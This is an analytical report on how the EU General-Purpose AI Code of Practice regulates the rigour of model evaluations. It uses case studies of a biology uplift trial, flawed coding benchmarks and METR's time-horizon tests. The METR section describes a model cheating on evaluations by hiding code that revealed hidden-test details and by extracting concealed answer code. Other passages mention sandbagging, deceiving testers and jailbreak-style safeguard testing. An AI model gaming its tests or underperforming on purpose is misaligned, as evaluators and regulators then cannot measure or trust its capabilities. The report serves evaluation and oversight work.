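# How the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets and checks the quality of model evaluations

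## What the Code requires of model evaluations and where the duty comes from

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Much of it deals with AI systems that serve a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that underlie chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. The Act calls a company that develops such a model and brings it to the EU market a "provider". Every provider must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, because their models could contribute to harm on a very large scale. One of these duties is to evaluate the model by testing what it can do, what it tends to do and what effects it has.

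The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, offers providers a way to meet these duties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers. The third chapter, on safety and security, contains the Code's rules on evaluation and applies only to providers of the most capable models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the Commission, sets out ten commitments and breaks them down into numbered measures and appendices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. However, the chapter does not name specific tests or set scores that a model must not exceed.

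### Which models fall under the duty

The evaluation duty applies to models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) of the Act defines such a risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a model can drop out of the class without changing as more advanced models appear.

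Capability is hard to establish before a model is tested, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption. On the day of publication, the chairs who led the drafting said that this proxy and the definition may diverge. In their statement, which accompanies the chapter on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* web page, they said they had assumed 5 to 15 providers, with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models in question. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the compute threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore measures other than compute. The drafters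 therefore designed the quality standards for a handful of very well-resourced companies.

### Article 55(1)(a) and a voluntary Code

Article 55(1)(a) requires a provider to evaluate its model in accordance with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The provider must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack or provoke the model, to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The other points of Article 55(1) cover assessing and mitigating those risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity.

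Point (a) names no protocol. A harmonised European standard would be the natural source of one, but none existed for this purpose when the duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Until such a standard appears, Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Compliance with a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the duties that the standard covers. The Code carries less legal weight, and its opening objectives include the caveat that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool, and the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. A signatory that has followed every measure has a strong argument that it complies, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission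 that supervises these providers, can still find that argument insufficient.

Article 55 places the same evaluation duty on a provider that does not sign the Code, but that provider must show compliance by other adequate means and work out for itself what those are.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has the same model evaluation commitments as the full signatories but must demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Meta, which publicly declined to sign in July 2025, is not on the list, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. The safety chapter probably does not currently apply to several of the smaller signatories, because they have no model in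 the systemic-risk class.

SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2026 as the year the rules become enforceable for new models and 2027 for models already on the market. The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and that month it sent providers its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests covered independent external model evaluations, among other subjects.

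### Measure 3.2 and the five parts of Appendix 3

Under the Code, a signatory first identifies the systemic risks of its model (Commitment 2), then analyses each one (Commitment 3), then decides whether they are acceptable (Commitment 4). If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Model evaluations are part of the analysis, along with general research, risk modelling, risk estimation and monitoring after release.

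Measure 3.2 of the Code commits signatories to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" to assess the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it is inclined to do), its affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) and its effects. Signatories must use methods appropriate for the model and the risk, and must use background research to inform the design. They must also include open-ended testing, which looks for behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

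The Code then gives examples of model evaluation methods: question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies (which compare what people achieve with and without the model), model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait to study it), simulations, and proxy evaluations that stand in for classified material. The glossary treats whatever follows "including" as a required minimum, but it has no such rule for examples. On this reading, open-ended testing is obligatory, but a signatory may skip any of the listed methods if it can defend another choice.

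The standard of quality is in Appendix 3, which has five parts.

- Appendix 3.1 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which means that a result is accurate within the test (internal validity), is a fair guide to behaviour outside it (external validity), and comes out the same for others (reproducibility).
- Appendix 3.2 deals with elicitation, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. Signatories must keep low the risk of understating the model's abilities and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose.
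- Appendix 3.3 concerns tests of the provider's own safeguards.
- Appendix 3.4 covers the people: their qualifications, and the model access, information, time, computing power and engineering support that they need.
- Appendix 3.5 adds evaluators from outside the company, with exceptions for models no riskier than an earlier assessed one and for cases where a timely search finds nobody qualified.

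Signatories must test their safeguards as broadly and deeply as their decision to accept the risk depends on them. If a provider argues that its model is harmless because it lacks the relevant knowledge, its filters and refusals matter little to the argument and need little testing. If the provider concedes that the model has the knowledge and relies on refusals to keep it from users, the refusals need thorough testing. The tests must include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) or retraining the model to remove the restrictions. The provider must take into account whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

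None of the five parts sets a result that the model must achieve. The provider uses the results to estimate risk, perhaps only with a label like "moderate", and judges that risk against acceptance criteria it has written itself. Measure 4.1 puts some limits on these criteria. For the risks that every signatory must assess, they must include measurable tiers defined by model capabilities, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. The provider must also leave a safety margin that accounts for, among other things, tests that may have understated what the model can do. The provider decides where the tiers lie and must justify its choice.

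### The four risks that the tests must serve

A signatory runs a structured search for its model's systemic risks. Measure 2.1 also requires it to assess four systemic risks, defined in Appendix 1.4, regardless of what the search finds.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors to obtain or use such weapons, or significantly increases the harm they could do. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure, that the model makes easier or more damaging. Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

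As these definitions show, one kind of test cannot cover all four risks. Whether a model "lowers barriers" depends on how people who have it compare with people who do not, so a virology quiz alone cannot settle the question. Loss of control depends largely on what a model is inclined to do, and its definition lists deception as one source, so the model may be working against the test. The definition of manipulation emphasizes conversations over many turns, which a set of single questions captures poorly.

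The list of four is also narrower than the range of risks the Commission wants providers to address. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's list at the start of enforcement had a fifth entry, threats to fundamental rights. Under the Code, fundamental rights are one of five general types of risk that providers consider when identifying risks themselves. Providers therefore have more say over whether and how to test for these threats than they do for the four.

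### When the criteria apply

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory assesses risk continuously over the life of the model, partly through "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, that "need not adhere to Appendix 3". It runs these at trigger points that it defines by criteria such as elapsed time, training compute, stage of development or breadth of user access. It must describe and justify the trigger points in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that sets out how it manages risk.

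The full assessment, including all of Appendix 3, is due at least once before the model goes on the market. It is due again when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's acceptability. Measure 7.6 gives examples: further training or new tools that change what the model can do, a serious incident or near miss, or progress in evaluation methods that shows the earlier assessment to be materially inaccurate. If the trigger is the signatory's own change to the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing that change. For its most capable models on the market, an update is also due every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will follow within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The signatory may reuse any parts of an earlier assessment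 that are still appropriate.

Under this division, a crude test can determine whether a rigorous one takes place, because lighter-touch results help to decide when a provider deepens its assessment or starts a full one. The risk is limited before release, because the provider must do the full assessment anyway, but it is greater afterwards. A provider that gives an existing model new tools has to judge whether the change is "material", and if its quick tests understate the change, it may see no reason to run better ones. The wording also leaves room for a long period of purely internal use, during which a model may never undergo a test that has to meet Appendix 3.

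### From the third draft to the final text

Drafting the Code took nine months and three published drafts, with hundreds of participants from companies, universities and civil society. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second 336. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, is the most useful for comparison with the final text because the chairs attached a note to each group of measures explaining what they had changed and why. It spread the rules on evaluation over about ten measures, whereas the final text covers evaluation in Measure 3.2 and one appendix.

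| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yardstick for rigour | Standards at least equal to scientific peer review; results for the AI Office at the level of a paper accepted by a major machine-learning conference or top-quartile journal | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, with glossary definitions; no comparison with scientific publishing |
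| Elicitation | State of the art, "appropriate and proportionate" to the risk | "At least" state of the art; must match both misuse actors and the expected use |
| Languages | Best efforts to cover all major European languages, where relevant to the risk | Modalities relevant to the risk; no clause on languages |
| Evaluators | Several team members, each with at least one of three listed qualifications | Much the same three qualifications, now "indicative" |
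| Sharing of tools | A duty on larger signatories, where necessary for assessing or mitigating risk | A recital that recognises the advantages of sharing |
| Tests during development | Milestones set before training, for example at every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute | Trigger points that the signatory chooses and justifies |

Most of these changes loosen the text, but the elicitation requirement became stricter. The draft took into account that some misuse actors could not fully draw out a model's abilities. The final version requires elicitation to at least match the level of those actors, and also to at least match the expected use context.

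The decision with the widest effect came earlier, between the second and third drafts. The chairs removed the key performance indicators (KPIs), measurable signs of compliance that the second draft had attached to many measures, and told stakeholders to expect none in the final Code. They repeatedly explained that the indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could satisfy the letter of a metric while defeating its purpose. In more specific notes, they said that an indicator for elicitation, which counted engineering hours, was insufficient and did not suit the size and structure of many providers. They also feared that the indicators on sharing tools might have created perverse incentives. They tightened the reporting duties instead.

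The chairs were surely right about the engineering hours, since a team can log a thousand hours and still not discover a model's main abilities. But the final text also has no equivalent of the peer-review standard, which was not a KPI and had remained after the KPIs were removed. That standard gave a supervisor something outside the industry to measure a report against. The chairs had conceded that existing scientific standards "might not be flawless" but still called them a suitable starting point.

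### Quality regulated, content left open

The Code therefore sets rules for how well a provider tests but leaves the choice of test to the provider. This approach has several advantages. Tests age quickly, and a benchmark that separated dangerous models from harmless ones in July 2025 may not do so two years later. A test named in the Code would be hard to replace, because the third draft assumed that signatories would have to sign any update. Providers would also optimise for a named test. The same draft warned that a shared test set could end up in training data, after which a good score would prove little. The four specified risks also call for different kinds of evidence, so a common list of tests would either be very long or fit some of the risks badly.

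The provider still has considerable discretion. It chooses the test, sets the risk tier against which it compares the result, and decides what the result means. The second draft had required risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", but the chairs dropped the requirement because it contradicted signatories' freedom to define their own tiers. Two companies with equally capable models can now reach different conclusions, and both may have complied with the Code. A supervisor who objects to a test has to argue that it was not "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", a definition that hardly narrows the dispute.

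The chapter contains some counterweights. Under Measure 10.1, when signatories rely on a particular method to show adherence, they must record why they chose it and give the AI Office that record on request. Under a recital, the whole chapter is to be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and in accordance with AI Office guidance. Much therefore depends on how much guidance the AI Office issues. The chairs asked for continuing guidance and regular reviews of the chapter, for instance every two years.

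Guidance has come piecemeal. The Signatory Taskforce, in which the signatories meet with the AI Office as chair, held its fourth session on 17 July 2026. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office explained at the session that analysis of how people actually use a model can form part of monitoring after release and feed into the risk assessment. It also said that providers may invoke "marginal risk" clauses, which let a provider relax its own safeguards on the ground that rival models already carry the risk, only in exceptional circumstances and on strict evidence. A separate workshop covered the qualifications of outside testers, and the AI Office reported on it in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In October 2026, more than fifteen months after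 the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret Commitment 8, which concerns responsibility for risk within a company. The study uses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, along with comparisons to other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist for the first of the commitment's three measures.

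## Internal validity, or whether the test result is accurate

Internal validity is the first of the three parts of rigour in Appendix 3.1. The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines a result as internally valid if it is "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and has no methodological shortcomings that could undermine it. Because the definition is limited to the evaluation setting, a virology quiz has internal validity if its score correctly reflects how well the model answers such questions under the conditions of the quiz. Whether the score predicts real help in a laboratory is a matter of external validity.

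The glossary then lists ways to show internal validity. Most are ordinary good practice in experiments: using large enough samples, measuring statistical significance and power, controlling for confounding variables, keeping test data out of training, re-running tests under varied conditions, inspecting trajectories (the full records of a model's steps and outputs in each run) and guarding against bias in human grading. The list also includes disclosing the test environment's settings and how the provider creates and manages new tests. Two more items, legible reasoning traces and techniques to counter a model's attempts to evade oversight, mostly help against sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms in a test.

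None of these examples is obligatory or includes a number, so a checker cannot tell from the Code when a sample is "large enough". A recital makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk, which tempers the phrase "as accurate as scientifically possible". That phrase sounds very strict because a larger sample is nearly always possible.

A checker who needs more detail than the Code gives can turn to *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which Paskov, Byun and colleagues wrote for the American research institution RAND. It appeared two months before the final Code and covers the same three parts of rigour. It compiles practices from machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics and biology and arranges them by the stages of an evaluation: design, implementation, execution and documentation. Some suggestions are for benchmarks, some for human uplift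 studies and some for any kind of test. Its intended readers include providers, outside testers, and policymakers who must judge whether an evaluation is rigorous.

RAND's compilation has no legal force. However, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, refers readers to it for the design of uplift studies, and the EU is one of the network's ten members. The AI Office could therefore reasonably ask a provider why it departed from RAND's suggestions.

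### Sample size, significance and power

A test score is an estimate. If a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, its true success rate on questions of that kind may be a few points higher or lower, and the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model scores, warns that a two-point gap between models on a few thousand questions is often within the noise. The arithmetic supports this. If two models each score around 80% on 2,000 questions and the scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 points either way. Asking the same questions ten times helps less than it seems to, because ten answers to one question are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

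The glossary refers to statistical significance and power. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. A checker would ask for the number of items and runs, an interval around each score, and a power calculation, made before the test, for the smallest effect that would change the provider's decision. Reporting only a percentage is a fault, and so is claiming "no difference" without stating how large a difference the test could have detected.

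Statistical power deserves more attention in safety testing than it usually gets. Most researchers try first to avoid false positives, so a small or noisy study tends to find no effect, even if one exists. In a study of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, finding no effect is reassuring, and a provider can get that result more easily by testing fewer people.

### The novice laboratory trial

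The best public example is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial of whether chatbots help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory to work on five tasks, which used harmless materials and together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the leading chatbots of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. The main outcome, which they registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with chatbots (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three.

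Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them, which would have given the trial 90% power with about 75 people per group. Both rates were too high, as were the 12% and 27% predicted by the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed. Because so few people in either group finished, the researchers call the trial underpowered. They put its power at about 36% for detecting an odds ratio of 2.0, which would be a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

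A supervisor can check how little the trial could have detected. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, is for a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. It uses the standard normal approximation, a two-sided test at the 5% level and 76 people per group.

- The standard error of the difference is √[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 76], or about 0.048.
- The true difference of 0.066 is therefore about 1.37 standard errors.
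- The test finds significance only beyond 1.96 standard errors, and the probability of getting there is Φ(1.37 − 1.96), or about 28%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
- For 80% power, each group needs (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² people, which is roughly 320.

The researchers' own figure is higher mainly because they used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and so has a lower threshold.

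A trial of this size would find "no significant difference" about 72% of the time if chatbots doubled the success rate, and 95% of the time if they made no difference. That finding alone is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely if chatbots make no difference, and someone who started at even odds between the two possibilities should move to about 57% for no difference. The actual counts add a little information, since the chatbot group did slightly worse. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling.

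A provider that wants to rely on such a trial should therefore state in advance how large an effect it could accept and show that the whole interval lies below that limit. If the limit were a doubling, this trial would not pass. The counterargument is the resources required, since participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average and a trial with 320 per group would need more than four times as many participants.

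A provider can also increase a test's statistical power by choosing an outcome that more people reach. With 76 people per group, the power to detect a doubling from 20% to 40% is about 79% by the same approximation. When Hong and colleagues looked at partial progress, people with chatbots were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome, but it suggests a modest benefit that the main result did not show.

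The cell culture task also shows how a significance threshold can mislead. In the chatbot group, 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). Among only those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant (P = 0.025), although the ratio between the groups barely changed, from 1.25 to 1.28. Anyone who could choose between these analyses after seeing the data could have reported either conclusion. Hong and colleagues had already made the full group their primary analysis, and a checker should ask any provider to commit to a primary analysis in advance.

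*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, follows an older tradition that separates low power from internal validity. In that tradition, the trial can be internally valid and still support few conclusions, whereas the Code's glossary treats sufficient power as part of internal validity. The guidelines also set a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. This suits a researcher who claims that AI helps people, but it makes it easier for a provider to reach the convenient conclusion that AI does not, because a trial like this one would have less than a 10% chance of detecting a doubling. The guidelines' emphasis on effect sizes and intervals is more useful for a supervisor.

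### Confounding variables and varied re-runs

A confounding variable is something other than the factor under study that differs between the conditions and affects the result. In trials with people, typical examples are control group members secretly using AI, models changing during the study, and more participants dropping out of one group than the other.

The laboratory trial had fairly good internal validity. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots on the control group's devices and on the network, and only four of the group's 76 members admitted occasional use in the exit survey. Removing those four changed no conclusion. The attendance figures imply that 12 people in the control group and 13 in the chatbot group fell short on attendance, so dropout was about even. By contrast, in an uplift study in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), the comparison group had to remember to add "-ai"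 to every search to turn off Google's AI summaries.

The chatbot group's treatment changed during the trial. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the end, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 followed on 18 August. The randomised-trial guidelines call for fixed model versions to prevent such changes. Participants could also choose which tasks to attempt and when, so the researchers acknowledge that they cannot cleanly estimate the effect on any single task.

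Tests without human participants have confounders too. If a provider compares two models but gives one a better prompt or a longer time limit, that advantage may explain the difference in scores. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), which defines internal validity much as the Code does, cites evidence that the phrasing of questions and the structure of a test can change results substantially. Refusals are another confounder. A model with its safeguards switched on may score badly on a biology test because it declines to answer, and a reader who sees only the score may conclude that it lacks the knowledge. Appendix 3.4 therefore requires engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates".

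The glossary's remedy is to run the test several times, in different environments, and to vary individual parts such as the strength of the prompts or the safeguards. Repeated runs also matter for reproducibility, but here they test whether the result depends on an arbitrary choice. A checker would ask for the settings of each variant and the spread of scores across them. It is a fault to present the best of several attempts as typical or to rely on a single run with a single prompt. When testers repeatedly adjust a prompt to get the model's best performance, the International Network advises them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the result.

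### Leaked answers and faulty tasks

A model that has seen the test questions during training can score well without having the skill being tested. The glossary mentions two defences. A train-test split keeps test data separate from training data. A canary string is a unique piece of text that test makers put in a test's files so that developers can recognise the files and filter them out of training data. Both defences depend on developers' discipline, and a test made from public material is particularly at risk of ending up in training data.

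The history of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, shows how internal validity can fail in practice. Each task comes from a real problem report in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the code and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 after three engineers had reviewed each candidate task, and scores on it became standard in model announcements. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting them.

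OpenAI audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include. For example, one task description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.

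These percentages apply only to tasks that models often failed, and the rest of the set probably has fewer flaws. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the apparent room for improvement may have come from flaws in the test.

The audit also found that models remembered some of the tasks, which can raise scores rather than lower them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a detail that the solution required, which was in the project's release notes but not in the task description. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. A second model checked the strongest cases to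 make sure GPT-5 had not given away the answer. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks affected, so readers cannot correct the scores for this.

In a risk assessment, tests that reject correct work are more dangerous than leaked answers. They make a model look less capable than it is, so a provider might place it below a risk tier it has reached. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, which errs on the side of caution but makes comparisons between models unreliable. A checker should ask where the test items came from, whether they were public before training ended, what filtering the provider applied, and whether anyone has checked the items that models fail most often.

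These questions also apply to newer tests. OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. After a similar review, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tasks had tests that checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass, which inflates scores.

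### Trajectories and the scoring rule

A final score does not show how the model got it, so someone has to read the trajectories. Depending on what they find, evaluators may have to decide what counts as success.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests the most capable models, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and works out the length of task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted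 concealed source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software.

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

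Every row uses the same model and runs. Only the rule differs, and the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Under METR's standard rule, the model is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. If the cheating runs count as successes, it is far ahead of both.

None of the three rules is clearly right. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate covers only what the model did by permitted means, and it may be too low because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. If cheating counts as success, the estimate credits the model with tasks it never did. Excluding the runs left METR without data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, hence the enormous interval. The choice should also depend on the purpose of the test. In an assessment of cyber risk, breaking the test's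 rules to reach a hidden file is evidence of a relevant skill, which scoring the run as a failure would hide.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model would not enable fully automated AI research on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. A provider could have followed METR's standard method and published only "11.3 hours", and readers would have had no sign of a problem. A checker should therefore ask what the provider decided about rule-breaking before the test, how many runs it affected, and what the result would be under the other rules for counting those runs. METR adds that a test's prompts and the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

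Reading trajectories can also improve the test itself. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* uses automated and manual analysis of run logs to find threats to the validity of CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers. The revised version has only 39 tasks, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. Removing bad tasks makes each result more accurate but leaves fewer results to average, so a provider may have to write new tasks to keep the test's statistical power.

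### Human and automated graders

When people grade the answers, their expectations can affect the grades. The glossary suggests blinding, which means graders do not know which model or group an answer came from, and measuring inter-annotator agreement, which is the extent to which graders working separately give the same mark.

In the laboratory trial, two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed those of both groups before anyone evaluated them. The researchers also lowered the success threshold for one task, virus production, after the trial had ended. This would normally be a serious fault, but it was acceptable here because they kept a dated record of the change and made it before they knew who was in which group, so they could not have deliberately favoured either one. They explained that participants had received too little material to reach the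 original threshold.

OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro shows how much a result can depend on the review method. Five engineers judged each flagged task from the task materials before they saw the automated analysis, and they considered 249 of the 731 tasks (34%) broken. A review that relied on AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 (27%). The engineers' judgements of the type of fault overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. Using both methods revealed the difference in the counts, and OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

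Language models increasingly do the grading. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) notes that such a judge can give the same material different scores on different runs, even with a fixed prompt, and so measures the judge's stability by running it five or ten times on each record. The International Network wants testers to compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that automating the grading can push testers towards questions that are easy for a machine to mark. A checker would ask what the graders knew, how many answers had more than one grader, how often the graders agreed and, for an automated judge, how closely its grades matched human ones. They cannot learn any of this from a report that gives only the judge's name.

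### What paper, raw data and a re-run can settle

Some of these checks require only a well-written report. A supervisor with the group sizes and success counts can redo the power calculation for the laboratory trial in minutes. A dated registration shows whether the provider chose its main outcome and its rule for dropouts before the results came in. The provider can also report the number of test items, the intervals, the origin of the questions and the agreement between graders. These checks take little effort but depend on complete reporting, so a provider that ran a test five times and described only one of the runs would pass.

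Outsiders can check more of a result if they have the raw data. METR could show the effect of the scoring rule because it had a record of each run and could mark the ones that involved cheating. With the same records, an outsider could recalculate the score under another rule or find refusals that the provider had counted as wrong answers. To find faulty tasks, they would also need the items, the hidden tests, and experts with time to read them. Signatories send the AI Office random samples of inputs and outputs, which it can use to check whether the answers look as the report describes them, but a few samples would rarely be enough to recompute a result.

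Other questions, such as whether a different prompt would have changed the score or whether the model had memorised the answers, need a new run with access to the model. OpenAI checked its rivals' models for memorised answers by questioning them directly, without needing their training data. A model that recites the official solution has certainly seen it, but a model that does not recite it may still have learned from it.

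Trials with people are the hardest to repeat. A second laboratory trial would take another eight weeks and another group of novices, and by then the provider may have replaced the models. A supervisor therefore has to rely on the registration, the protocol and the individual records, and needs to ask for any additional participants before the trial begins.

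## External validity, or whether the result holds outside the test

External validity is the extent to which a test result holds when people use the model. The glossary of the Code of Practice requires evaluations to be "suitably calibrated" so that their results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour in other settings. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had already proposed external validity, internal validity, reproducibility and portability as criteria for EU evaluations. The Code lists the first three but not portability.

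The glossary suggests that a provider document the test environment, how it differs from the real-world context, and how diverse it is. These items describe the test, but the glossary doesn't mention calibration in the ordinary sense of comparing an instrument's readings with known values, as when someone checks a thermometer in boiling water. A provider could honestly describe a test that has almost nothing in common with real use, and the description would show only that the result is a poor proxy. The documentation therefore also needs a reasoned estimate of whether each difference makes the score too high or too low as a guide to real behaviour.

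A test score understates what a model can do for its users if the test gives the model fewer tools than they will have, and overstates it if the test removes real obstacles, such as security staff who would notice an intrusion. Under the Code's second recital, the real-world conditions to compare the test with are the system architecture, other software that may contain the model, and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee them. How closely the test set-up must match that expected use is a matter of elicitation.

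Testing in varied environments helps because a result that holds across several of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. But the environments have to differ in ways that matter for the risk. For example, ten simulated networks with different operating systems but no defenders don't show how a model would perform against a defended network. The documentation of a test environment can also be wrong. In 2026, some environments that evaluators had believed were isolated turned out to be connected to real systems.

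### From risk scenario to score

Measure 2.2 requires signatories to develop scenarios in which each systemic risk might occur, and Measure 3.3 requires them to base their risk modelling on these. For example, someone with little training might try to recreate a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help. The provider then decides which of the model's skills would matter in that scenario, finds a task that requires the skill, scores the model on the task, and compares the score with a risk tier. Each of these steps can go wrong independently. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, likewise begins by settling what the claim is about.

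| Step | What the provider has to justify | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario to skill | The skill is a real obstacle for the person in the scenario | The provider tests knowledge of viruses, but the person's main obstacle is obtaining materials |
| Skill to task | The task requires the skill in a realistic form | Multiple-choice questions test recognition of a right answer, but the person needs help with a failed experiment |
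| Task to score | The score reflects success at the task | Faulty tests or leaked answers distort the score |
| Score to risk tier | Crossing the threshold marks a real change in risk | The provider sets the threshold at expert level, but a novice could do harm with much weaker help |

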